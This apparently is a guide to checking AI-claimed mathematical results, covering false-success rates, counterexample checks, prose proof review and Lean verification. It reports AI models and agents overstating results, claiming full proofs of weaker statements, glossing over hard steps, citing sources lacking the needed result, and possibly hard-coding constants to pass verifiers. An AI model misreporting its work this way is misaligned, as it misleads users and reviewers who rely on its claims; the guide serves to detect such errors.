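eggsyntax acknowledges in a footnote that the experiment doesn't quite apply to pure mathematics, but suggests no replacement. A reasonable substitute is to test the claimed theorem on cases small enough to work out by hand. The conjecture about closed loops would fail this test at six vertices, where two separate triangles refute it. A failed case disproves a theorem in minutes, but a theorem that holds in every small case may still be false.

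Charlie Steiner, a commenter, called the experimental step the weakest part of the post. Scientists also do observational studies, build equipment and explain existing results, and Steiner thought a rigid definition of science would make the intended readers feel excluded. Steiner would rather ask whether readers know the state of the art and have done the hard work of making their idea useful to other scientists. Eggsyntax agreed with most of this but feared that readers who had been fooled would take any exception as permission to skip the test. Steiner's questions probably suit a theorem better than the experimental step does, because someone who doesn't know the best previous result on a conjecture is unlikely to notice that a proof has gone wrong.

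One weakness of the fresh-model check is that it replaces one model's opinion with another's. A reader commenting under the post tried the prompt on their own essay, which they considered crank-flavoured. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it lavishly, although GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were more critical. Criticism from a fresh model is more useful than approval because it can point to a particular false step for the user to check. AI reviewers also miss errors in long proofs, so a proof still needs checking after a model approves it.

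### A worked example

Bayes' theorem combines a model's success rate with how often it falsely reports success to give the probability that a reported success is real. Suppose a hypothetical model attempts 1,000 open problems, solves 10% of them, and reports all 100 successes. If it also reports success on 30% of its 900 failures, it makes 270 false reports, and 100 of its 370 reports, or about 27%, are true. If it does so on only 2% of its failures, it makes 18 false reports, and 100 of its 118 reports, or about 85%, are true.

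In general, if p is the success rate and f is the share of failures that the model reports as successes, the probability that a reported success is real is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The difficulty of the problem matters as much as the model's honesty. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of 68 Erdős conjectures, or about 3%, with one attempt at each. The table uses that real success rate for hard problems and an invented 50% for easier ones, and combines each with the same two invented rates of false reports.

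| Success rate | Claims success on 30% of failures | Claims success on 2% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 98% |
| 10% | 27% | 85% |
| 3% | 9% | 60% |

A model whose habits don't change can thus deserve trust on exercises and deep suspicion on famous conjectures. A hundred correct homework answers show users how reliable a chatbot is on exercises (the top row), but a report of solving an Erdős problem belongs in the bottom row.

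Aletheia's results are fairly close to the 27% case. If we leave out the 12 ambiguous answers and assume that everything its own check rejected was wrong, it succeeded on 63 of 688 problems, or 9%, and put forward wrong answers for 137 of the other 625, or 22%. The formula gives 31.5%, which necessarily matches the graders' count. If only the 13 answers to the intended questions count as successes, Aletheia's claims were right 6.5% of the time.

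### What to request before checking anything

Checking a proof can take an expert days, while asking for the following takes a few minutes. A person with a real result should be able to supply most of it.

1. **The exact statement.** Ask for the theorem in full, with its definitions, and for the place where the conjecture was published. The name of a conjecture is not enough, as the 50 Aletheia answers to unintended questions show.
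2. **The artefact.** This means the complete graph, proof or Lean file, since an outline may leave out the only difficult part. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, report that AI solutions often treated routine steps meticulously and glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by citing papers that did not contain the result.
3. **The full transcript and prompt.** These show what the person contributed and whether the model had permission to fail. Abouzaid and colleagues asked participants in their public experiment for a complete transcript for similar reasons. Tool logs belong with it. In the run that *Viva La Vida* describes, the system recorded three rejections of a proof, but one of them was only a failed connection to the reviewing model.
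4. **The model version.** "ChatGPT" covers models with very different rates of false claims. Ask for the exact name and settings, and for the checkpoint if the model was still in training.
5. **The number of attempts.** Ask about failures on the same problem and on any others that the person tried. Across repeated runs in *FrontierMath Erdős*, GPT-6 Astra proved one conjecture in four attempts out of four and two others in one attempt out of three. The successful transcript alone would not reveal the difference.

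If no artefact arrives, all anyone has is the model's claim, and the conjecture remains open. The claim may still be true, and someone with a rough idea of the rates can estimate how likely that is and decide whether to keep asking, but mathematicians have nothing to check or build on. A company's announcement may be more likely to be true than a claim from an anonymous chat, though companies seldom disclose their failures.

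If a model says it has a proof but doesn't show it, asking it to write the proof out produces a new attempt. If the new proof is correct, the theorem holds, whether or not the model had a proof when it first claimed one. The new text is what needs checking, and it should count as another attempt in the total. Until there is such a text, an accurate list of results would record the theorem as "claimed, no proof seen", with the model's name and the date.

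## Checking a counterexample by computation

The easiest artefacts to check are finite objects such as graphs, grids of numbers or formulas. For example, a Hadamard matrix of order 668 is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a researcher at Anthropic reported the first one in August 2026 and credited three people and Claude. The number of possible grids of this size has more than 134,000 digits, so nobody could search them all, but a laptop can test one grid in seconds by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows.

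Wang, Motwani and colleagues call this difference the generator-verifier gap in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). Where the gap is wide, the model's honesty hardly matters, because a grid that passes the test is a Hadamard matrix however the model produced it. The graph that refuted Conjecture 91 on the WOWII list in July 2026 is this kind of object, and so are two counterexamples to better-known conjectures from that month, a delivery network and a formula.

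### A network with seven points

Suppose a depot supplies several customers through a network of one-way connections. The planner may want to split a delivery between two routes, but a shipment often has to stay in one piece. Dinitz, Garg and Goemans proved in 1999 that a planner can always turn a split plan into an unsplit one without increasing the load on any connection by more than the size of the largest delivery. Goemans then conjectured that the planner could do this without raising the total cost. A network that GPT-5.6 Pro gave Dmitry Rybin is a counterexample to this conjecture. *Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the network's data in full.

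The depot is s, the junctions are u, v and w, and the customers are A, B and C. Each customer has one route with a paid connection and one free route.

| Customer | Units needed | Paid route | Free route | Split plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | s → A, at 2 per unit | s → u → v → A | 10 paid, 5 free |
| B | 10 | s → B, at 3 per unit | s → u → v → w → B | 6 paid, 4 free |
| C | 15 | s → u → C, at 2 per unit | s → u → v → w → C | 10 paid, 5 free |

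The split plan costs 10 × 2 + 6 × 3 + 10 × 2 = 58. It puts 24 units on the connection s → u: 5 for A, 4 for B and all 15 for C, since both of C's routes start there. It puts 14 units on u → v and 9 on v → w. The largest delivery is 15, so an unsplit plan may put up to 39, 29 and 24 units on these three connections. The other six connections each serve a single customer, so they can't go over their limits.

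Each of the three customers has two routes, so there are eight unsplit plans. Sending any customer's whole delivery by its paid route costs 30.

| Customers on free routes | s → u (limit 39) | u → v (limit 29) | v → w (limit 24) | Cost | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0 | 0 | 90 | Yes |
| A | 30 | 15 | 0 | 60 | Yes |
| B | 25 | 10 | 10 | 60 | Yes |
| C | 15 | 15 | 15 | 60 | Yes |
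| A and B | **40** | 25 | 10 | 30 | No |
| A and C | 30 | **30** | 15 | 30 | No |
| B and C | 25 | 25 | **25** | 30 | No |
| A, B and C | **40** | **40** | **25** | 0 | No |

The cheapest unsplit plan within the limits costs 60, which is more than 58, so the conjecture is false. Any two free routes together overload a shared connection by exactly one unit, so an unsplit plan can use only one of them and saves 30 on the full price of 90. The split plan sends a third of A's goods, two fifths of B's and a third of C's for free. Those shares add up to 16/15 of a delivery, so the split plan saves 32 and costs 58.

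Anyone can check the table by hand in a few minutes, but the search took GPT-5.6 Pro more than five hours. According to its output, it tested 7,626 candidate networks in the first round without success. Ge and colleagues calculate that even with the right layout, and with costs restricted to the three paid connections, only about one in 1.2 million choices of deliveries, splits and costs gives a counterexample. Specialists have accepted the result, and *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy* (2026) lists the conjecture as disproved by Rybin with help from AI.

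### A formula that fits in a post

The Jacobian conjecture had attracted many false proofs, some by famous mathematicians, before Levent Alpöge refuted it in a short post on X. The post supplied the headline for Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Alpöge's map takes a point (x, y, z) to a new point with these coordinates:

- $(1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)$
- $y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)$
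- $2x - 3x^2y - x^3z$

A map that sends two different points to the same place can't be reversed, because you can't tell from the result which point it came from. A counterexample therefore needs two such points, as well as a Jacobian determinant (the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives) that is a nonzero constant. The following program tests both conditions using SymPy, a free computer algebra library for Python.

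```python
from sympy import symbols, Matrix, Rational as Q, expand

x, y, z = symbols("x y z")
a = 1 + x*y
b = 4 + 3*x*y
F = Matrix([
    a**3*z + a*b*y**2,
    y + 3*x*(a**2*z + b*y**2),
    x*(2 - 3*x*y - x**2*z)])

print(expand(F.jacobian([x, y, z]).det()))
for p in [(0, 0, Q(-1, 4)), (1, Q(-3, 2), Q(13, 2)), (-1, Q(3, 2), Q(13, 2))]:
    print(list(F.subs(dict(zip((x, y, z), p)))))
```

The program first prints the determinant, −2. All the terms containing x, y or z have cancelled, so the determinant has this value everywhere. The program then prints the same image, (−1/4, 0, 0), for three different points. Part of this is easy to confirm by hand. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), the third coordinate of the image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* runs a similar test in three lines of Mathematica. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and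 very unsettling change’*, reports that the result had been verified by the time Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, woke up the next morning.

Finding the formula was far harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Terence Tao calculated that the determinant of a map of this degree could have about 1,300 non-constant terms, all of which have to cancel. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients, so the map's three polynomials have at most 360 to adjust, far fewer than the number of conditions. Tao thought it very unlikely that the map was found by brute force.

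The formula refutes the conjecture in three dimensions and in every higher dimension, because one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. It doesn't settle the two-dimensional case, and Ramos and colleagues explicitly make no claim about that case in their Isabelle proof. A report that "the Jacobian conjecture is false" is therefore correct, but showing that it is false in two dimensions would need a different counterexample.

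### How to run a check, and how it can fail

The same five steps suit most finite counterexamples.

1. Restate the conjecture from its source, with every definition. Names can mislead. Rybin's prompt asked for a counterexample to the "Dinitz Garg Goemans conjecture", but what those three published together is the theorem, which still holds. The conjecture goes back to a private communication from Goemans in January 2000, so a checker has to work from later papers, and their versions differ. *Single-Source Unsplittable Flows in Planar Graphs* (2023) states that a computer can find a suitable unsplit plan in polynomial time, while Ge and colleagues state only that one exists. The network refutes both versions, since a computer can't find a plan that doesn't exist. In other cases the reading decides the verdict. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an Erdős problem in *FrontierMath Erdős* where an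 agent disproved the claim under one meaning of "density" and proved it under another, while a third reading remains open.

2. Write a checker from that statement, without using the model's explanation of why its example works. Suppose someone adds a free connection from s to v to the network. Customer A can now use s → v → A, which leaves room for B's free route, and the cheapest permitted plan drops to 30. A checker that copied the model's list of six routes would miss this and still report 60. Many of GPT-5.6 Pro's early candidates failed for this reason, because joining small pieces of network created routes that it had not intended. Afrasyab (2026), in *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow*, avoided the problem with a program that works out every route from the list of connections. If the same model writes both the example and the checker, it may misread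 the definition in the same way twice. It helps to use a different model, and better still to have a person compare the code with the published statement. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, used Claude for help with the proofs and OpenAI's Codex for help with checking them.

3. Use whole numbers and fractions instead of rounded decimals. In ordinary computer arithmetic 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3, so a load that exactly meets its limit can appear to break it. Margins can be very small. Afrasyab built a larger network on the same principle, with a tighter load limit, in which the split plan costs 905/102 and the cheapest permitted unsplit plan costs 906/102. Both round to 8.9.

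4. Test every condition in the conjecture, including those that seem too obvious to mention. For the network, the split plan has to deliver the full amounts, and no connection may have a negative cost. For the Jacobian conjecture, the determinant has to be constant, and it isn't enough for it to be nonzero everywhere. Gao recalls that Sergey Pinchuk had already found a polynomial map of the real plane that sends different points to the same place and has a determinant that is never zero. Pinchuk's determinant varies from point to point, so the map doesn't refute the conjecture, but a careless checker would announce that it did.

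5. Run the checker on cases with known answers, including some that it should reject. Ge and colleagues give six more counterexamples on the same seven points. In one, the deliveries are 9, 7 and 9, the free routes carry 2, 4 and 2 units, and the paid connections cost 7, 9 and 7 per unit. The checker should find a split cost of 125 and a cheapest unsplit cost of 126. For a case that should fail, take Rybin's network and lower the price of s → B from 3 to 2. The split plan then costs 52 and the cheapest permitted unsplit plan costs 50, so the example no longer works. The 1999 theorem gives another test: it guarantees at least one plan within the limits, so a checker that finds none has a bug.

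A mistake in the check can also make it reject a valid counterexample. If the checker omits the fact that C's paid route uses s → u, it will allow A and B to take their free routes together at a cost of 30, and reject Rybin's network. It is worth working through the failing case by hand before telling someone that their example fails.

### Benchmarks built on checkable objects

Wang and colleagues used the generator-verifier gap to build HorizonMath, a test with 113 problems, most of them unsolved. Some require an exact formula for a number that mathematicians know only as a decimal. Others require an object that beats a published record or one that nobody has yet found. Wang and colleagues report six new results from the test, three by GPT-5.4 Pro and three by GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, which included the Hadamard matrix, has a separate checking program, called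 a verifier, for each problem.

Adamczewski and Bloom, who chose Lean for their own benchmark, argue that these checks are far from reliable and can err in both directions. A false positive is a wrong answer that passes. HorizonMath accepts a formula if it matches the known decimal to as many as 20 digits, which is strong evidence but not a proof. Near misses occur in mathematics. For example, $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ differs from a whole number by less than a trillionth. A model could also compute the decimal and present it as a formula. To discourage this, HorizonMath shows the model at most five significant figures and has a language model look for hard-coded constants and forbidden numerical methods. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the verdict then depends on how well such filters work. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that some of its verifiers also accept strong numerical evidence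 instead of proof. For instance, a program that factored certain large integers quickly enough would suggest a mathematical breakthrough but would not prove a general result.

A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects or can't recognise. Epoch AI tests its verifiers on variants of the problems with known solutions, but in July 2026 it had to remove two problems whose verifiers did not detect correct solutions reliably enough. One required a surface with many singularities and the other an algorithm about knots.

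A model's failure on one of these problems is also hard to interpret, because the object it was looking for may not exist. Epoch AI roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. It later withdrew another problem because it was no longer confident that any counterexample would be small enough to check.

Most conjectures don't fit this format. The cycle double cover conjecture turned out to be true, so no search for counterexamples could have settled it. Some false conjectures also have no finite counterexample. The unit distance conjecture is about how fast the number of unit distances can grow as the number of points increases without limit, so no single arrangement of points could refute it. OpenAI's disproof therefore needed a written argument.

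## Checking a proof written in prose

Mathematicians check a written proof by reading it. A journal editor sends the paper to one or more specialists, called referees, who usually review it unpaid and alongside their own research. They seldom redo every calculation. They spend most of their time on the steps that look new or risky, so they can miss a mistake in a routine step.

The effort needed to check a proof depends on its length and clarity. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. After years of review, referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify it as a whole, according to *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express. The July 2026 proof of the cycle double cover conjecture is much easier to check. The mathematician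 Jim Geelen rewrote it in three short sections.

### Covering every edge twice

Four points with an edge between every two of them form a graph like the corners and edges of a triangular pyramid. The edges of each face form a loop, and the four loops together use each edge exactly twice because each edge borders two faces. The conjecture is that every graph has such a collection of loops unless it has a bridge, which is an edge that lies on no loop.

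The same idea works for any bridgeless graph that can be drawn on paper without crossings, since every edge then has a region on each side. The hard cases are graphs that can't be drawn that way. In *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, Zhang (2026) uses a 1987 letter from the graph theorist Bill Tutte to date the problem back at least 80 years, though press reports called it 50 years old.

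### The key step

Geelen (2026), in *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem*, starts from two older facts. It is enough to prove the conjecture for graphs in which exactly three edges meet at every vertex. And François Jaeger proved in 1979 that one can label the edges of any bridgeless graph with three-bit strings, never using 000, so that the labels at each vertex add up to 000. (The addition is bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0.)

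OpenAI's proof reuses the eight three-bit strings as colours. The aim is to give each edge two colours so that every colour occurs an even number of times at every vertex. The edges of each colour then split into loops, and each edge lies on exactly two loops because it has two colours.

At a single vertex this is easy. If the labels there are a, b and c, the edge labelled a gets the colours b and c, the edge labelled b gets a and c, and the edge labelled c gets a and b. Each colour then occurs twice. But this rule may give an edge different colours at its two ends. The proof therefore adds a three-bit shift, chosen for each vertex, to all the colours at that vertex. Each colour still occurs twice there, and with the right shifts every edge has the same colours at both ends.

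For one labelling of the pyramid, the shifts 000 at A, 001 at B, 010 at C and 100 at D work:

| Edge | Label | Colours from the first end | Colours from the second end | Colours after the shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 110 | 101, 011 | 100, 010 | 101, 011 |
| AC | 101 | 110, 011 | 100, 001 | 110, 011 |
| AD | 011 | 110, 101 | 010, 001 | 110, 101 |
| BC | 100 | 110, 010 | 101, 001 | 111, 011 |
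| BD | 010 | 110, 100 | 011, 001 | 111, 101 |
| CD | 001 | 101, 100 | 011, 010 | 111, 110 |

The two ends disagree on all six edges before the shifts and agree on all six afterwards. The colour 011 is now on AB, AC and BC, which form a triangle, and each of the other three colours in use is on one of the other three triangles.

The remaining step is to show that suitable shifts always exist. Finding them means solving a system of linear equations in bits, with three equations for each edge. Such a system has no solution only if some of its equations add up to 0 = 1. Suppose the left sides of a set of equations cancel, and call an edge active if the set contains at least one of its three equations. Oum (2026), in *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI*, calculates that each vertex contributes 1 to the sum of the right sides if an odd number of its edges are active, and 0 otherwise.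 Adding up over all the vertices counts every active edge twice, once at each end, so the total is even. The equations therefore add up to 0 = 0, and the system has a solution. The same double counting shows that the degrees in a graph have an even sum.

### How the proof was found, and who has checked it

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the model found the proof in just under an hour, using 64 subagents in parallel. The prompt included instructions to assume that a complete proof existed and to reject partial results. Most of the subagents were not given information about which approach looked most promising, so that they would try different ones. Others checked each candidate proof against a list of typical errors, such as mistaking a closed path that crosses itself for a loop, or simplifying a graph in a way that creates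 a new bridge.

Thomas Bloom called the result "a very nice proof" and thought someone could have discovered it in the 1980s. He imagines a person trying the natural labelling, seeing the linear algebra fail, and giving up, while the model kept trying small variations. OpenAI's paper left out the earlier work that the proof resembles. Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, told Howlett that the proof was surprisingly short for a conjecture that had received so much attention. Both mathematicians reacted within days, and The Decoder reported that others had not yet fully verified the proof.

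Geelen's rewrite is dated July 20, eleven days after OpenAI's paper. He wrote it to clarify the proof for himself and claims no new insights, but a rewrite like this is better evidence than a quick endorsement, because someone who puts every step into their own words is likely to get stuck where a step doesn't follow. By August 4, Sang-il Oum, of the Institute for Basic Science in South Korea, had written a longer version suitable for advanced undergraduates. It uses only two published theorems without proving them. Oum also changed how the proof chooses colours and replaced part of the linear algebra, so the result doesn't depend on OpenAI's exact wording.

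The two versions aren't entirely independent of the model, since Oum used GPT-5.6 for parts of the revision. Still, the conjecture is now a theorem, with a proof short enough for any graph theorist to check in an afternoon. Other researchers have begun to cite it, as in *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers* (2026).

### Nine readers for the unit distance disproof

The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture needed more readers because it joins two distant fields. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows barely faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced a proof that, for infinitely many n, some arrangement of n points has at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The model's proof didn't give a value for δ. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that 0.014 works, which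 means about 1% more pairs per point each time the number of points doubles.

Nine outside mathematicians, including Bloom, Tim Gowers and Daniel Litt, checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that Bloom judged the original proof "completely valid", although the nine significantly improved it by making it shorter and more general.

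They could also explain why earlier attempts had failed. Erdős's grid comes from a number system that extends the whole numbers. The obvious way to improve on it is to choose a richer system and take larger and larger pieces of it, but Sawin found that this leads back to Erdős's bound. The model instead kept the scale fixed and moved to a richer system at each step. This explanation makes a hidden error less likely because it shows where the new proof departs from the failed attempts.

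OpenAI published the companion paper with its own announcement, so this was not anonymous refereeing. But the nine put their names to the result, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that others used related techniques to solve other important problems within days. The arrangement would be hard to repeat on a large scale. Nine readers for each of the more than 700 papers in OpenAI's October release would mean over 6,000 readings.

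### AI reviewers and one-sided checking

AI reviewers can reduce that workload if they don't reject the correct proofs. When nine out of ten proofs are wrong, a reviewer that rejects everything is right 90% of the time but useless, because it finds none of the correct proofs. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore cap the share of valid proofs that a reviewer may reject, such as at 5%, and try to reject as many invalid proofs as possible within that cap. They call this one-sided verification because it treats losing a rare correct proof as the more serious mistake.

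The OSVerify system separates finding possible errors from deciding whether they are real. A proposer examines the whole proof, then its halves, then smaller pieces, and lists suspected errors in each. A validator then receives one suspected error at a time, along with the full proof, and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial. The validator repeats this classification, 16 times in the main tests, and OSVerify rejects the proof if any single error is classified as substantial often enough. The design is based on the idea that a model judges a specific suspected error better than it judges a long proof as a whole.

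On research-level proofs from First Proof, with a cap of 5%, OSVerify rejected 58% of the invalid ones. Asking the same model for 16 verdicts on the whole proof and counting the votes caught only 36%. Nie and colleagues give a formula that turns such figures into the number of proofs an expert must read for each valid one:

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − m))

Here p is the share of proofs that are valid, r is the share of invalid proofs that the reviewer rejects, and m is the share of valid proofs that it rejects. If one proof in ten is valid, an expert with no filter reads ten proofs for each valid one. Voting reduces this to about seven, and OSVerify to about five.

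Those figures probably overstate OSVerify's performance a little, because Nie and colleagues set the rejection thresholds on the same proofs they used to measure it. The test also included only 35 valid proofs, so a 5% cap on false rejections allowed only one. On the other hand, they deliberately used a weak model. Still, 42% of the invalid proofs passed, so passing the check doesn't establish that a proof is correct.

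With stronger models, OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived the corrections. A paper can contain a false step and still reach a true and provable result, so a reader who finds an error should check whether the proof can be repaired before declaring the theorem false. Sometimes the repair is difficult. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an AI-assisted manuscript on a conjecture by Joel Kamnitzer. OSVerify found a major error in it, GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the repaired proof.

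### Twelve checks that found nothing

The Manin constant is a whole number attached to certain elliptic curves, which number theorists use to study equations. A conjecture more than 50 years old says that the constant is always 1 or −1. Chi, Liu and Nie (2026), in *On The Manin Constant*, proved the conjecture with AI help and recorded how they checked the proof.

In the first attempt, AI agents claimed to have proved the full conjecture, but the authors found that the agents had proved only a weaker statement. After further prompting, the agents produced a proof of the full conjecture. Chi ran 12 independent checks of this proof with Claude Opus 5.5 and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, and all 12 reported no mistakes.

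Liu then ran OSVerify, which found that the draft wrongly claimed a certain power series always has rational coefficients. The claim fails for some curves over the p-adic numbers, which extend the rationals. The error affected three places in the draft, and OSVerify suggested a fix for them. A second run with a newer model found nothing more.

The successful check used GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra, which some of the failed checks used, so the method of checking may have mattered more than the strength of the model. One case isn't enough to establish that, and Liu helped to develop both OSVerify and the proof. But the case shows that 12 approvals can be weak evidence that a proof is correct. If a model misses a particular kind of error 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, 12 checks will all miss it about 28% of the time. In practice the checks aren't independent,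 because copies of a model tend to overlook the same things.

AI reviewers can find gaps in human work too. *Invariant Primes in Lubin-Tate Space and Hovey-Strickland at Every Height* (2026) began with a human idea for proving a conjecture in topology. It reports that ChatGPT found a problem in the original proof of one theorem and suggested a repair, which the author then rewrote and checked.

### A procedure for reading a proof

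A reader with limited time can work in this order:

1. Find the step that does what earlier attempts could not. In the cycle double cover proof it is the choice of shifts, together with the double counting that shows they exist. In the unit distance disproof it is the move to richer number systems at a fixed scale. Read this step line by line. If a proof of a famous conjecture seems to consist entirely of routine steps, either everyone else missed something easy or one of those steps is wrong, and the second is more common.

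2. Find out where the proof uses each condition in the theorem. The cycle double cover theorem is false for graphs with bridges, so a proof that never used their absence would have to be wrong. Here the condition enters through Jaeger's labels. Add up the labels at all the vertices on one side of a bridge. Every other edge on that side counts twice and cancels, leaving only the label of the bridge, which would have to be 000. The labelling rules forbid that.

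3. Test the lemmas on small cases. The table for the pyramid tests the method of shifts on a graph with six edges. Small cases also expose bad summaries. Howlett writes that eight well-chosen loops are always enough, but ten points with an edge between every two need at least nine. Nine edges meet at each point, and covering them twice takes 18 uses, while a loop through the point accounts for only two. What the proof actually gives is eight colours, and the edges of one colour can form many separate loops.

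4. Look up the cited theorems and compare their exact statements with what the proof needs. An AI agent called Rethlas once needed a theorem from a copyrighted book but had instructions to quote every cited result in full. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes how it cited a survey article instead, where the corresponding theorem lacked the very assertion that the proof required. The theorem in the book was fine, but anyone following the citation would have found a gap.

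5. Choose reviewers that are independent of the model that wrote the proof. Use a model from another developer in a fresh conversation, and ask it to look for specific errors in one part at a time. Then have a person judge each objection. *The Primitive Generalized Fermat Equation x^3+y^5=z^7* (2026), a paper written with substantial AI help, says plainly that its AI reviews are neither mathematical certificates nor a substitute for independent human review.

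The first two steps will often be enough to reject a bad proof in a long paper, but accepting a good one requires all five steps and probably a specialist.

### Technical debt and the case for machine checks

In software, technical debt is the future work that programmers create when they take a shortcut. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), a guest essay on Terence Tao's blog, the mathematician Henry Cohn applies the idea to proofs. He argues that the point of academic mathematics is understanding, and that answers alone have limited value. AI models solve problems much better than they explain the solutions, so their proofs are often cryptic and needlessly complicated. Someone else has to do the unpleasant work of making sense of them, and the community gives little credit for it.

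Tao makes a similar argument in different terms. In a talk at Stanford he spoke of "proof indigestion", because AI systems can produce and verify proofs faster than people can understand them. The Decoder reports that he judges whether a solution is finished by whether someone can give a talk about it and answer questions. In November he criticized the AI companies more harshly. *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that they sit on a pile of this waste and "do some minimal cleanup". A human proof usually comes with an account of how its author found it, and Tao worries that AI-assisted proofs leave almost all of this out, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*.

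How serious a problem unfinished checking is depends on the proof. Geelen and Oum did most of the checking for the cycle double cover theorem within a month, because the argument was short and the problem was famous. Few people will do the same for a 100-page proof of an obscure result.

No one can check the longest proofs by reading them, which is why Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a proof checker is the right referee for such proofs. Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. A language model that reviews prose offers no comparable guarantee. Tao thinks the amount of AI one can usefully employ is "roughly proportionate to how stringent your verification is", according to The Decoder's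 *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*.

Machine checking doesn't answer Cohn's complaint, since a person can confirm that a Lean proof is correct and learn nothing from it. But it lets people use a result before anyone fully understands it. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) builds on an OpenAI manuscript and relies on that manuscript's formal proof instead of its text. The author still worked through the new paper's own proofs and checked the cited results against their sources.

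## Checking a Lean file

A person still has to read the theorem's statement and definitions in a Lean file, but a computer can check the proof, whether it has five lines or 17 million, as the Riemann proof does. The check's reliability depends on how someone runs it. In July 2026, two separate proof checkers accepted a Lean file presented as a refutation of a famous conjecture, even though its proof was worthless.

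### Proofs as terms

Lean treats every statement as a type, which is a description of a kind of object, and treats a proof of the statement as an object of that type. Checking a proof then means checking that an expression has the type it should. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```lean
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

A and B are any two statements, and h is a proof of "A and B". The first part of h, h.1, proves A, and the second, h.2, proves B. The expression after `:=` combines them in the opposite order, which gives a proof of "B and A". If the expression were ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, it would have a proof of A where a proof of B belongs, and Lean would reject the file.

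Programmers call such an expression a term. Most proofs need terms far too long to write by hand, so authors write short commands called tactics. A part of Lean called the elaborator runs the tactics and builds the term. The elaborator is large and has bugs, so Lean passes the finished term to the kernel, a much smaller program that checks every step against a fixed set of rules. If a faulty tactic builds a bad term, the kernel should reject it. The kernel's result depends only on the term, so the proof's author doesn't need to be trustworthy and can even be a model that found the proof by guessing.

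This argument covers the kernel but not everything around it. A Lean file can also run other code while Lean compiles it. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post from September 2026, explains that a file can replace the code that handles the word "theorem", so the text on the screen no longer means what it appears to mean. Most of the checks below are meant to ensure that the right term reaches an unmodified kernel.

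### A theorem about a party

This file proves the earlier party example, that seven people can't each shake hands with exactly three of the others.

```lean
import Mathlib

def AllShakeThree (G : SimpleGraph (Fin 7)) [DecidableRel G.Adj] : Prop :=
  ∀ v, G.degree v = 3

theorem no_such_party (G : SimpleGraph (Fin 7)) [DecidableRel G.Adj] :
    ¬ AllShakeThree G := by
  intro h
  unfold AllShakeThree at h
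  have key := G.sum_degrees_eq_twice_card_edges
  simp only [h, Finset.sum_const, Finset.card_univ, Fintype.card_fin,
    smul_eq_mul] at key
  omega
```

| Line | Part | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `import Mathlib` | Library | Load Mathlib, which defines graphs and degrees |
| `def AllShakeThree` | Definition | A graph G on seven points has this property if every point v has degree 3 |
| `theorem no_such_party` | Statement | No graph on seven points has the property (¬ means "not") |
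| `intro h` | Proof | Suppose that G does have it, and call this assumption h |
| `unfold` | Proof | Replace the name of the property with its definition |
| `have key` | Proof | Recall Mathlib's theorem that the degrees sum to twice the number of edges |
| `simp only` | Proof | Put in 3 for each degree, which gives 7 × 3 = 2 × the number of edges |
| `omega` | Proof | No whole number of edges satisfies this, so the assumption was false |

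`Fin 7` is Lean's name for a set of seven points. The part in square brackets assumes a way to tell whether two points share an edge, which Lean needs to count the edges.

Someone who trusts the kernel can skip the five steps of the proof, but not the definition. Suppose an author changes the 3 in the definition to a 7. The line that states the theorem stays the same, and the proof still works unchanged because 7 × 7 is also odd. But the theorem now means only that seven people can't each shake hands with seven others, which is obvious because there are only six others for each person.

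### Checking a file from an untrusted source

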